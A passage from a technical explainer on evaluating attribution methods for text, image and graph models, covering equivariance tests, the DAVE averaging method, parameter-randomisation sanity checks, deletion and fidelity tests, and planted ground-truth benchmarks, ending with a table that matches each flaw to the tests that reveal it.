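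For the edge network that joins endpoint states in node-number order, averaging the scores over two numberings, the original and its reverse, is enough, because reversing the numbers swaps the endpoints of every edge. On the path 1–2–3–4, the averaged scores are 0.73, 0.86 and 0.63, so the middle edge now ranks highest, as it does under deletion.

### DAVE: averaging for vision transformers

*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026), a recent method for image models, builds this kind of average into the explanation. Vision transformers process square patches of an image as tokens, and their attributions often show the grid of patches. *DAVE* is designed to remove such patterns by keeping the part of the attribution that moves with the image under small transformations.

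DAVE first splits the gradient into two parts. Each layer multiplies its input by weights that depend on the input, such as attention weights. One part of the gradient comes from the current weights, and the other comes from how those weights would change with the input. DAVE keeps only the first part. For f(x) = x · x at x = 3, treating one factor as the weight, the gradient is 6 and DAVE keeps 3. Multiplying 3 by the input gives 9, which is the output, whereas gradient times input gives 18.

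DAVE then repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Add random noise to the image, then shift it by up to a tenth of its size, rotate it by up to 20° and flip it horizontally half the time.
2. Compute the effective weight of each pixel for the chosen class.
3. Undo the shift, rotation and flip on the resulting map.

It averages the maps and multiplies the result by the original image. Wróbel and colleagues chose the 20° limit because the models' predictions changed little within it.

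The proof of exact equivariance doesn't apply to DAVE because it averages over a limited range of rotations. If a user turns the image by 15°, DAVE averages over angles from −5° to 35° relative to the original image, instead of −20° to 20°. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that their average is not an exact projection onto equivariant maps, but show that it leaves an already equivariant map unchanged and, if the transformations preserve lengths, never increases the overall size of a map.

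In one test, Wróbel and colleagues placed four images of different classes in a grid and measured the share of positive attribution in the correct image. An attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 25%. DAVE scored between 51% and 66% on four standard models and beat the best competing method by 1.4 to 11.9 percentage points. They also measured the share of attribution inside a box around the object. DAVE scored highest on three of the four models, but on ViT-B it scored 78.6%, against 80.8% for the best competitor. When they removed the lowest-scoring pixels first, the models' predictions were most stable when DAVE's scores set the order.

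These results cover the whole method, so they don't isolate the effect of averaging. They also measure localisation and faithfulness instead of equivariance. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests averaging more directly by adding a similar average over 50 transformed images to another attribution method for a vision transformer. The share of attribution on the object rose only from 0.509 to 0.520, with overlapping confidence intervals. A faithfulness measure based on changing pixels, for which lower is better, worsened from 6.97 to 7.72. The time per image rose about 50-fold, from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds.

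### When the model is not invariant

Neither proof in this section relies on the model being invariant, so averaging produces a perfectly invariant or equivariant explanation of any model, even one whose explanations should not have that property. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that enforcing invariance makes sense only if the model is itself invariant.

The review model that doubles the weight of the last word outputs +4 for "dull but charming" and −1 for "charming but dull". Averaging the correct attributions over all six word orders, after undoing each reordering, gives −2.67 to "dull", 0 to "but" and +4 to "charming" for both reviews. These scores add up to 1.33, which matches neither output, and they don't show that word order decides whether the review counts as positive.

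The averaged scores describe a different model, which runs the original on all six orders and averages the outputs. This holds for any method that treats relabelled problems alike and whose scores for an average of models are the average of its scores for each model. For such a method, undoing the transformation turns the explanation of f at ρ[g]x into the explanation, at x, of the model that applies ρ[g] and then f. Averaging these explanations gives the explanation of the averaged model. If users run the averaged model, the repaired explanation is the right one to show them.

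If the model should be invariant but is not, the fix is to change the model. Jiao and colleagues point out that an image classifier may keep its prediction after a flip or rotation but rely on a different part of the image, and that making the explanation more symmetric doesn't correct this. They search for a small set of regions that supports the prediction, then retrain the model so that the same search on the transformed image selects the corresponding regions in the same order. On ImageNet-1K, this raised average accuracy on transformed images by 0.55 percentage points for one network and 0.33 for another, and lowered accuracy on the original images by at most 0.30 points.

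## What a pass or a failure shows about faithfulness

Even with the padding fault, an explanation averaged over word orders gets an equivariance score of 1, although it then ranks the words in reverse. So an explanation can be perfectly equivariant and still be wrong. Whether a faithful explanation can fail the test depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe.

### Equivariant explanations that are wrong

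The model f = c_good − 2·c_good·c_not outputs −1 for "not good film". The table shows six ways to score the three words. All six have an equivariance score of 1, but only deletion and ordinary Integrated Gradients describe the model.

| Explainer | "not" | "good" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same score for every token | +1 | +1 | +1 |
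| Fixed list of sentiment words | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients with the sign reversed | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of an untrained network | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

Equal scores pass because reordering three identical numbers changes nothing. The word list passes because each score depends only on the word. The list doesn't use the model at all, and it gives "good" a score of +1 in a text where removing "good" would raise the model's output. Many readers would still find that score convincing, because "good" is usually praise.

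Reversing the sign multiplies both the expected and the actual explanation by −1. This leaves their cosine similarity, rank correlation and largest absolute difference unchanged, so no choice of similarity measure will reveal the fault. A developer can easily reverse the sign by accident by differentiating the loss instead of the class score, because the loss falls as the score of the correct class rises.

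The gradients in the last row are computed correctly, but they come from the wrong model, an additive network with random weights. A bag-of-words network ignores word order whatever its weights are, so the proof for gradient saliency also covers the untrained network. The same holds for message-passing networks. When the architecture alone guarantees the symmetry, a pass is no evidence that the explanation reflects anything the network learned.

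### Must a faithful explanation pass?

Crabbé and van der Schaar claim that any faithful explanation of an invariant model has to agree with the model's invariance. To see what this requires, let A(f, x) be the set of all faithful answers to a question about the model f and the input x. If we renumber the positions in both, the answers should change only in their numbering. By the general argument for equivariance, an invariant f is unaffected by the renumbering, so

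A(f, ρ[g]x) = ρ′[g]A(f, x).

If each set contains exactly one explanation, this is the equivariance equation. The conclusion depends on three premises:

- The explanation concerns only the function from inputs to outputs. A program can change under renumbering even if its outputs do not.
- The question does not single out a position. Otherwise, reordering the input changes the question.
- There is only one correct answer. If there are several, the sets must match, but two individual answers need not.

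### A maximum found by scanning

Suppose a model gives "fine" the value 1, "good" the value 2 and "superb" the value 3, and outputs the largest value in the text. It reads from left to right and replaces its stored value whenever it reaches a larger one. The output for "fine good superb" is 3 whatever the order of the words.

A developer debugging the program might ask which words changed the stored value. In "fine good superb", all three did, so the answer is (1, 1, 1). In "superb good fine", only "superb" did, so the answer is (1, 0, 0). Both answers are correct, but equivariance would require (1, 1, 1) for the second text too. With "fine good superb" as the original, the equivariance score over all six orders is 0.77.

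One could reply that the developer asked about the program, which is not symmetric. Renumbering the positions in both the text and the program makes the program scan from right to left. It then changes its stored value three times on "superb good fine", as expected from the general argument. A user who asks instead about the function the program computes can use deletion, which scores "superb" 1 and the other words 0 in every order.

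Sundararajan and colleagues would reject the developer's answer as an attribution, because they require identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. But it accurately describes the computation. A recurrent network, which reads tokens one at a time, could also learn a function that ignores order, and a correct account of its intermediate steps could fail the test. A failure can't be explained this way for a bag-of-words network, which adds up all its tokens in one step, or for a message-passing network, which applies the same rule to every node. Apart from rounding, their computations have no order for an explanation to describe.

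### A comparison with a particular text

Suppose an editor changes the draft "superb but tedious" to "dull but charming" and asks how each replacement affected the additive review model's output. The answer is (−6, 0, +6), as in the earlier calculation with "superb but tedious" as the baseline. If the editor had changed the draft to "charming but dull" instead, the answer would have been (−1, 0, +1). Both answers are correct, even though equivariance would require the second to be (+6, 0, −6).

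Here, the draft is part of the question, because "dull" replaced "superb" in the first case and "tedious" in the second. Reordering the draft and the review in the same way keeps each pair of words together, so the scores move with their words.

The same numbers would be misleading if the software had compared the review with a stored text that the user had not chosen. The user would read −6 as the contribution of "dull" when it is the difference between "dull" and "superb". The failure shows that the scores depend on a reference text with different words in different positions, which is a fault only if the user did not ask for that comparison.

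### Two subgraphs that are each enough

In the earlier two-bond molecule, either bond is enough to preserve the prediction. If the two bonds are also interchangeable, a method that returns whichever bond the software stores first can change its answer when the atoms are renumbered, although both answers are correct. The impossibility result for graphs shows that no rule that returns a single smallest set can avoid this.

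The pair of alternatives satisfies the symmetry, so a method passes if it reports both. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research by Agarwal and colleagues, who allow for several correct answers by comparing an explanation with every subgraph on a hand-made list of valid ones and keeping the best match.

Whether one bond counts as a faithful explanation also depends on how we define faithfulness. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) requires an explanation to be both sufficient (changing the rest of the graph has little effect on the prediction) and necessary (changing the explanation itself has a large effect). It defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of the two scores. If we score each property from 0 to 1 and test it by deletion, one bond scores 1 for sufficiency but 0 for necessity, because the other bond preserves the prediction after the first is deleted.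 Its degree of faithfulness is therefore 0. An explanation that includes both bonds scores 1 on both properties.

The paper proves that "trivial explanations", its term for those that highlight a minimal subgraph that distinguishes the class, have zero faithfulness on some tasks. Under this definition of faithfulness, neither answer in the two-bond example is faithful, so the example does not show a faithful explanation failing the symmetry test. It is still a counterexample for a user who wants only one sufficient reason.

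### How much error a failure proves

These reasons for failure don't apply to exact Shapley values or ablation when the baseline row is the same at every position, because each method then has one correct answer that depends only on the function. If software for either method fails the test on an exactly invariant model by more than rounding error, at least one of the two explanations being compared is wrong.

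The size of the mismatch also limits how accurate the explanations can be. Let e*(x) be the correct explanation, which is equivariant. Reordering scores does not change the length of a vector, so the triangle inequality gives

‖e(ρ[g]x) − ρ′[g]e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(ρ[g]x) − e*(ρ[g]x)‖ + ‖e(x) − e*(x)‖.

At least one of the two errors on the right is therefore at least half the mismatch. With the stored baseline "good film film", the expected explanation for "good film not" is (−1, 0, −3) and the actual one is (0, 0, −2). The mismatch is √2 ≈ 1.41, so at least one explanation is at least about 0.71 from the correct attribution. The tester can establish this without knowing the correct attribution. If we take deletion's scores as correct, both explanations have an error of 1.

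The inequality also explains why a pass shows little about faithfulness, because when the mismatch is 0, the inequality allows errors of any size. For example, reversed Integrated Gradients has no mismatch on "not good film", but its error is 2 when measured against ordinary Integrated Gradients. For a random method, the bound applies to individual runs, so a large mismatch shows that some runs are inaccurate even if their average is correct.

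### Functionally equivalent and untrained models

Other tests keep the text fixed and change the model. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) uses two. One checks whether explanations are similar for two trained models that make nearly the same predictions. The other checks whether explanations differ between a trained model and an untrained one, as they should.

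They used four transformer encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets of financial headlines, film-review sentences, full film reviews and biographies. Each classifier averages an encoder's token states and passes the result through two more layers. For the second trained model, they repeated the training with different initial random weights in these two layers. For the untrained model, they replaced only the weights of these two layers in the first trained model with random ones.

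The two trained models predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of the test texts. Zafar and colleagues explained up to 1,000 texts per dataset. They compared explanations only for texts where the two models agreed, using the Jaccard similarity between the top 25% of tokens in each model's explanation. The table shows the averages over the 16 combinations of encoder and dataset. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing random sets of tokens.

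| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

In a long text, two random selections of a quarter of the tokens would share about 1/16 of the tokens and together cover about 7/16, giving a similarity of about 14%. All the results are well above this chance level. But only KernelSHAP clearly separated the trained models from the untrained ones. With gradient saliency, the two similarities were within 10 percentage points of each other in 14 of the 16 combinations.

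The low similarity between different trained models' explanations does not prove that the explanations are wrong. Implementation invariance applies only to networks with equal outputs on all inputs, and two classifiers can agree on most labels while giving different probabilities and relying on different words. Integrated Gradients is provably implementation-invariant, so its similarity must be only 56% because the models' functions differ or because the integral is approximated. Zafar and colleagues suggest a related cause, which is that a review may contain several words of praise, any of which supports the same class. KernelSHAP also samples at random, so some of its disagreement may be noise.

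The high similarity with the untrained model could also occur with faithful explanation methods, because both models share the encoder, where most of the processing happens, and only the untrained model's last two layers are random. The gradient methods also reduced each token's scores to the length of a vector, which removes the signs. Two models that used the same words in opposite ways could therefore have the same top tokens.

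A tester can make the comparison exact by rewriting a trained network without changing its function. In a layer with ReLU units, which set negative values to 0, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every network output unchanged. Doubling and halving are exact in normal computer arithmetic, so any substantial change in the attribution violates implementation invariance. Detecting violations in other methods requires other rewritings. For example, regrouping (x₁x₂)x₃ as x₁(x₂x₃) changes the Deep SHAP scores.

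An explanation method that scores words from a fixed list passes every invariance test because its scores never change, so testers also need to compare a method's explanations of the trained model with its explanations of an untrained one.

### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, repeated the two tests with whole sentences as features. They used the same four encoders on film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, which gave 12 combinations. With KernelSHAP, the median similarity between the two trained models' explanations was higher for sentences than for tokens in all combinations except the four on Wikipedia articles. The median similarity between trained and untrained models' explanations was lower for sentences, as it should be, in 10 combinations. With Integrated Gradients, sentences did better in most cases when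 comparing trained models, but worse when comparing trained with untrained ones.

Sentence scores also varied less between runs than token scores. Across 10 runs on the same input, the top quarter of sentences overlapped more than the top quarter of tokens in every combination, with a median gain of 12 to 67 percentage points for trained models. This advantage came from removing whole sentences during the calculation. When Zafar and colleagues instead added up token scores to get sentence scores, the sentence scores often varied more than the token scores.

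Part of the difference arises because a review has fewer sentences than tokens. For BERT on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for the two trained models in 53% of reviews, while the top quarter of tokens was never identical. A few top sentences are much easier to match exactly than dozens of top tokens. The trained and untrained models had no top sentences in common in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two randomly chosen pairs share no sentence 54% of the time. A comparison of sentences with tokens should therefore include a chance level for each.

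### Randomising the parameters

The comparison with an untrained model comes from research on images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95%. These networks had to memorise the labels, so their explanations should differ from those of normally trained networks.

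Gradient saliency changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at the ReLU units during the backward pass, stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues compared such methods to an edge detector, which highlights outlines in an image without using a model. These outlines can look like a convincing explanation because they trace the objects in the image.

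For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on the similarity measure. When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, the rank correlation stayed high, and the heatmaps still showed the outline of the object. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and baseline, so a black pixel scores 0 against a black baseline in any network. These zeros are correct for both the trained and the randomized network, and they raise the similarity, as padding does in a short review.

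*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of these sanity checks depend on the data. It used images with several objects and separate models trained to identify different ones, such as a shape and a digit. In this version, both ordinary gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero after randomising only the last layer and stayed there as further layers were randomised. The test therefore gave little information about how sensitive Integrated Gradients is to the lower layers.

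In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) applied the test to text by randomising the last layer of BERT-based classifiers. They compared leave-one-out deletion with input marginalisation, which replaces a word with several likely alternatives from a language model and averages the results. On film-review sentences, the sign of a word's score changed 71.41% of the time for deletion and 62.27% for input marginalisation. If the signs before and after randomisation were independent and equally often positive and negative, only half would change. Both methods exceed that, so the difference between them is hard to interpret, though Pham and colleagues treat more changes as better.

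They found a clearer problem with individual words. In "hot air balloons", a language model can predict each word from the other two. Input marginalisation therefore mostly replaces "hot" with itself and gives it a score near zero, whatever the classifier does. The score stayed near zero for all three randomised classifiers they show.

For a bag-of-words model, parameter randomisation catches the methods that return equal scores, the word list or the gradients of a different network, because their output doesn't change when the tester randomises the model. It misses the reversed sign, because reversed scores change exactly as much as correct ones. A method that returns pure noise also passes, because its scores change on every run. The tester therefore also needs the rerun control, to check whether the explanations are stable when the weights stay the same.

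### Deletion tests for text

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring features and measures the change in the model's output. The additive model's output for "dull but charming" is +1. The correct attribution ranks "charming" first, and removing it lowers the output to −2. An attribution with reversed signs ranks "dull" first, and removing it raises the output to +3. The test catches the reversed signs, but only if the tester ranks words by their signed scores.

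For Integrated Gradients, adding up the scores is a check that takes less computation. The scores for "not good film" should add up to −1, the difference in output between the text and the baseline. The reversed scores add up to +1, so they fail the check.

Deletion tests create unusual inputs, on which the model may behave differently than on real text. Pham and colleagues found that deleting one token lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points on three datasets, while deleting about half the tokens, as LIME does on average, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. If a classifier's output changes after many deletions, the cause may be the missing words or the broken text that remains.

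Replacing the deleted words with plausible ones creates a different bias. Pham and colleagues removed up to 20% of the tokens and measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where lower is better. On film-review sentences, when the test deleted words, the explainer that deletes words scored better than input marginalisation, which replaces them (0.424 to 0.473). When the test replaced words using BERT, input marginalisation scored better (0.492 to 0.507). Each explainer scored better than the other when the test removed words in the same way as that explainer.

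One solution is to delete the top words from the training texts and then train a new classifier. If the words were important, its accuracy should be low. Deleting 10% of the words reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 74.6% when they were ranked by leave-one-out scores, 76.2% with input marginalisation and 89.2% with random scores. But the retrained classifier is a different model. For example, if every positive review contains both "superb" and "touching", and the original model uses only "superb", a faithful explanation will cause "superb" to be deleted, but the new model can remain accurate by learning from "touching".

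Zafar and colleagues ran another deletion test on the untrained classifiers. To change BERT's prediction on film-review sentences, they had to remove 26% of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49% in random order. An untrained network is still a function, and a faithful explanation should identify the words that affect its output. Zafar and colleagues regard the result as a failure because the model had not been trained, but it shows only that a good deletion score doesn't require the model to have learned anything useful.

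### Fidelity tests for graphs

Graph researchers often call the equivalent test fidelity. *GInX-Eval* (2023) defines it as the absolute difference between the probability of the correct class given the whole graph and its probability given only the explanation subgraph. If the probability is 0.90 for a molecule and 0.85 for the reported bonds alone, the fidelity is 0.05, where 0 is best. If the reported bonds are few and separate, they may be unlike any molecule in the training data. The paper also repeats the criticism that removal favours features far from their baseline values, since setting a feature to its baseline changes little if it was already close.

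If a network always predicts one class, every subgraph seems sufficient. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found faithfulness measures unreliable for a network that predicted the majority class too often. It compared explanations with random subgraphs, which can reveal this problem because they score well too.

*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) showed that graph faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. They change the graph in different ways, such as deleting all the irrelevant edges or only a random subset, and an explanation can score high on one measure and low on another. In one experiment, three networks had sufficiency scores of 81, 78 and 65 when the test could replace the rest of the graph with part of another graph. When the test only deleted edges, the scores were 82, 84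 and 73, which reversed the order of the first two networks. The standard deviations were 1 to 7 points, so this reversal could be due to chance.

Azzolin and colleagues' objection to common measures of necessity is better supported, because they prove it. These measures delete either the whole explanation or each of its edges with a fixed probability. Either way, the chance of deleting a relevant edge does not depend on how many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. They propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. For example, if the test deletes one edge at random and only one edge is relevant, it removes that edge half the time from a two-edge explanation but only a tenth of the time from a ten-edge explanation. Adding irrelevant edges therefore lowers the explanation's score.

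In one paper's experiment, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised an existing necessity score from 18 to 21, where higher is better. The paper's own score fell from 54 to 34.

They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Some graph networks are injective, meaning that different neighbourhoods always produce different internal states. Every edge within reach can then affect the output, so a perfectly faithful explanation of a node's prediction has to include all of them. Such an explanation would also pass the renumbering test, but it would not show the user which edges matter most. The result does not cover modular networks, which first select a subgraph and then classify only that.

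*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the subgraph a modular network outputs as its explanation can be unrelated to how the network infers the label.

### Planted ground truth

A tester can also build a task with a known answer. In graph benchmarks, researchers often attach a small pattern, such as the five-node house, to a random graph and make the label depend on that pattern. They then check whether the explanation identifies it.

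The choice of score matters because the pattern is small. *Zorro* (2021) describes an example with five house nodes and 100 other nodes. An explanation that selects no nodes classifies 100 of the 105 nodes correctly, an accuracy of 95%. Selecting five wrong nodes still gives an accuracy of 90%, although precision, the share of selected nodes that belong to the pattern, is 0. If the planted pattern is symmetric, the score should also accept every equivalent answer, because otherwise the score can depend on the order of the edge list.

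The planted pattern determines the label, but the network may use something else to predict it. If attaching a house always adds six edges, for example, a network could learn to count edges. An explanation that highlighted the whole graph would then describe the network better than one that highlighted the house. Before scoring any explanations, the tester should remove or move the pattern and check how the network responds.

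The same idea works for a bag-of-words model. Suppose we label a review positive if it contains "Tuesday" and negative otherwise, and train a classifier on these labels. The sentiment word list gives "Tuesday" a score of 0, so the list fails the test. Setting the model's weights by hand, as in the "not good film" example, makes the test cleaner, because the tester then knows the function exactly and can calculate the correct scores, including their signs. But small models don't show how a method's approximations behave on a large network, so the tester should also run the other tests on the network that people will use.

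### Which tests reveal which flaw

The table assumes an exactly invariant model. "Equivalent models" means two networks that compute exactly the same function.

| Flaw | Example | Tests that reveal it | Tests that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | Fixed list of sentiment words | Parameter randomisation; planted truth with an unusual cue | Reordering; rerun control; equivalent models |
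| Position bias | Baseline with different words in different positions | Reordering, compared with the rerun control | Rerun control alone; parameter randomisation; equivalent models |
| Random noise | GradientSHAP with few samples | Rerun control with new seeds | Parameter randomisation; any test with a single fixed seed |
| Wrong sign | Integrated Gradients with the sign reversed | Deletion in order of signed scores; adding up the scores; planted truth with known signs | Reordering; rerun control; parameter randomisation; any test that uses only absolute scores |
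| Arbitrary tie | One of two interchangeable bonds in a top-k report | Shuffling the edge list and comparing reports; checking for split orbits | Rerun control with a fixed edge order; reordering applied only to the full scores; sufficiency tests |
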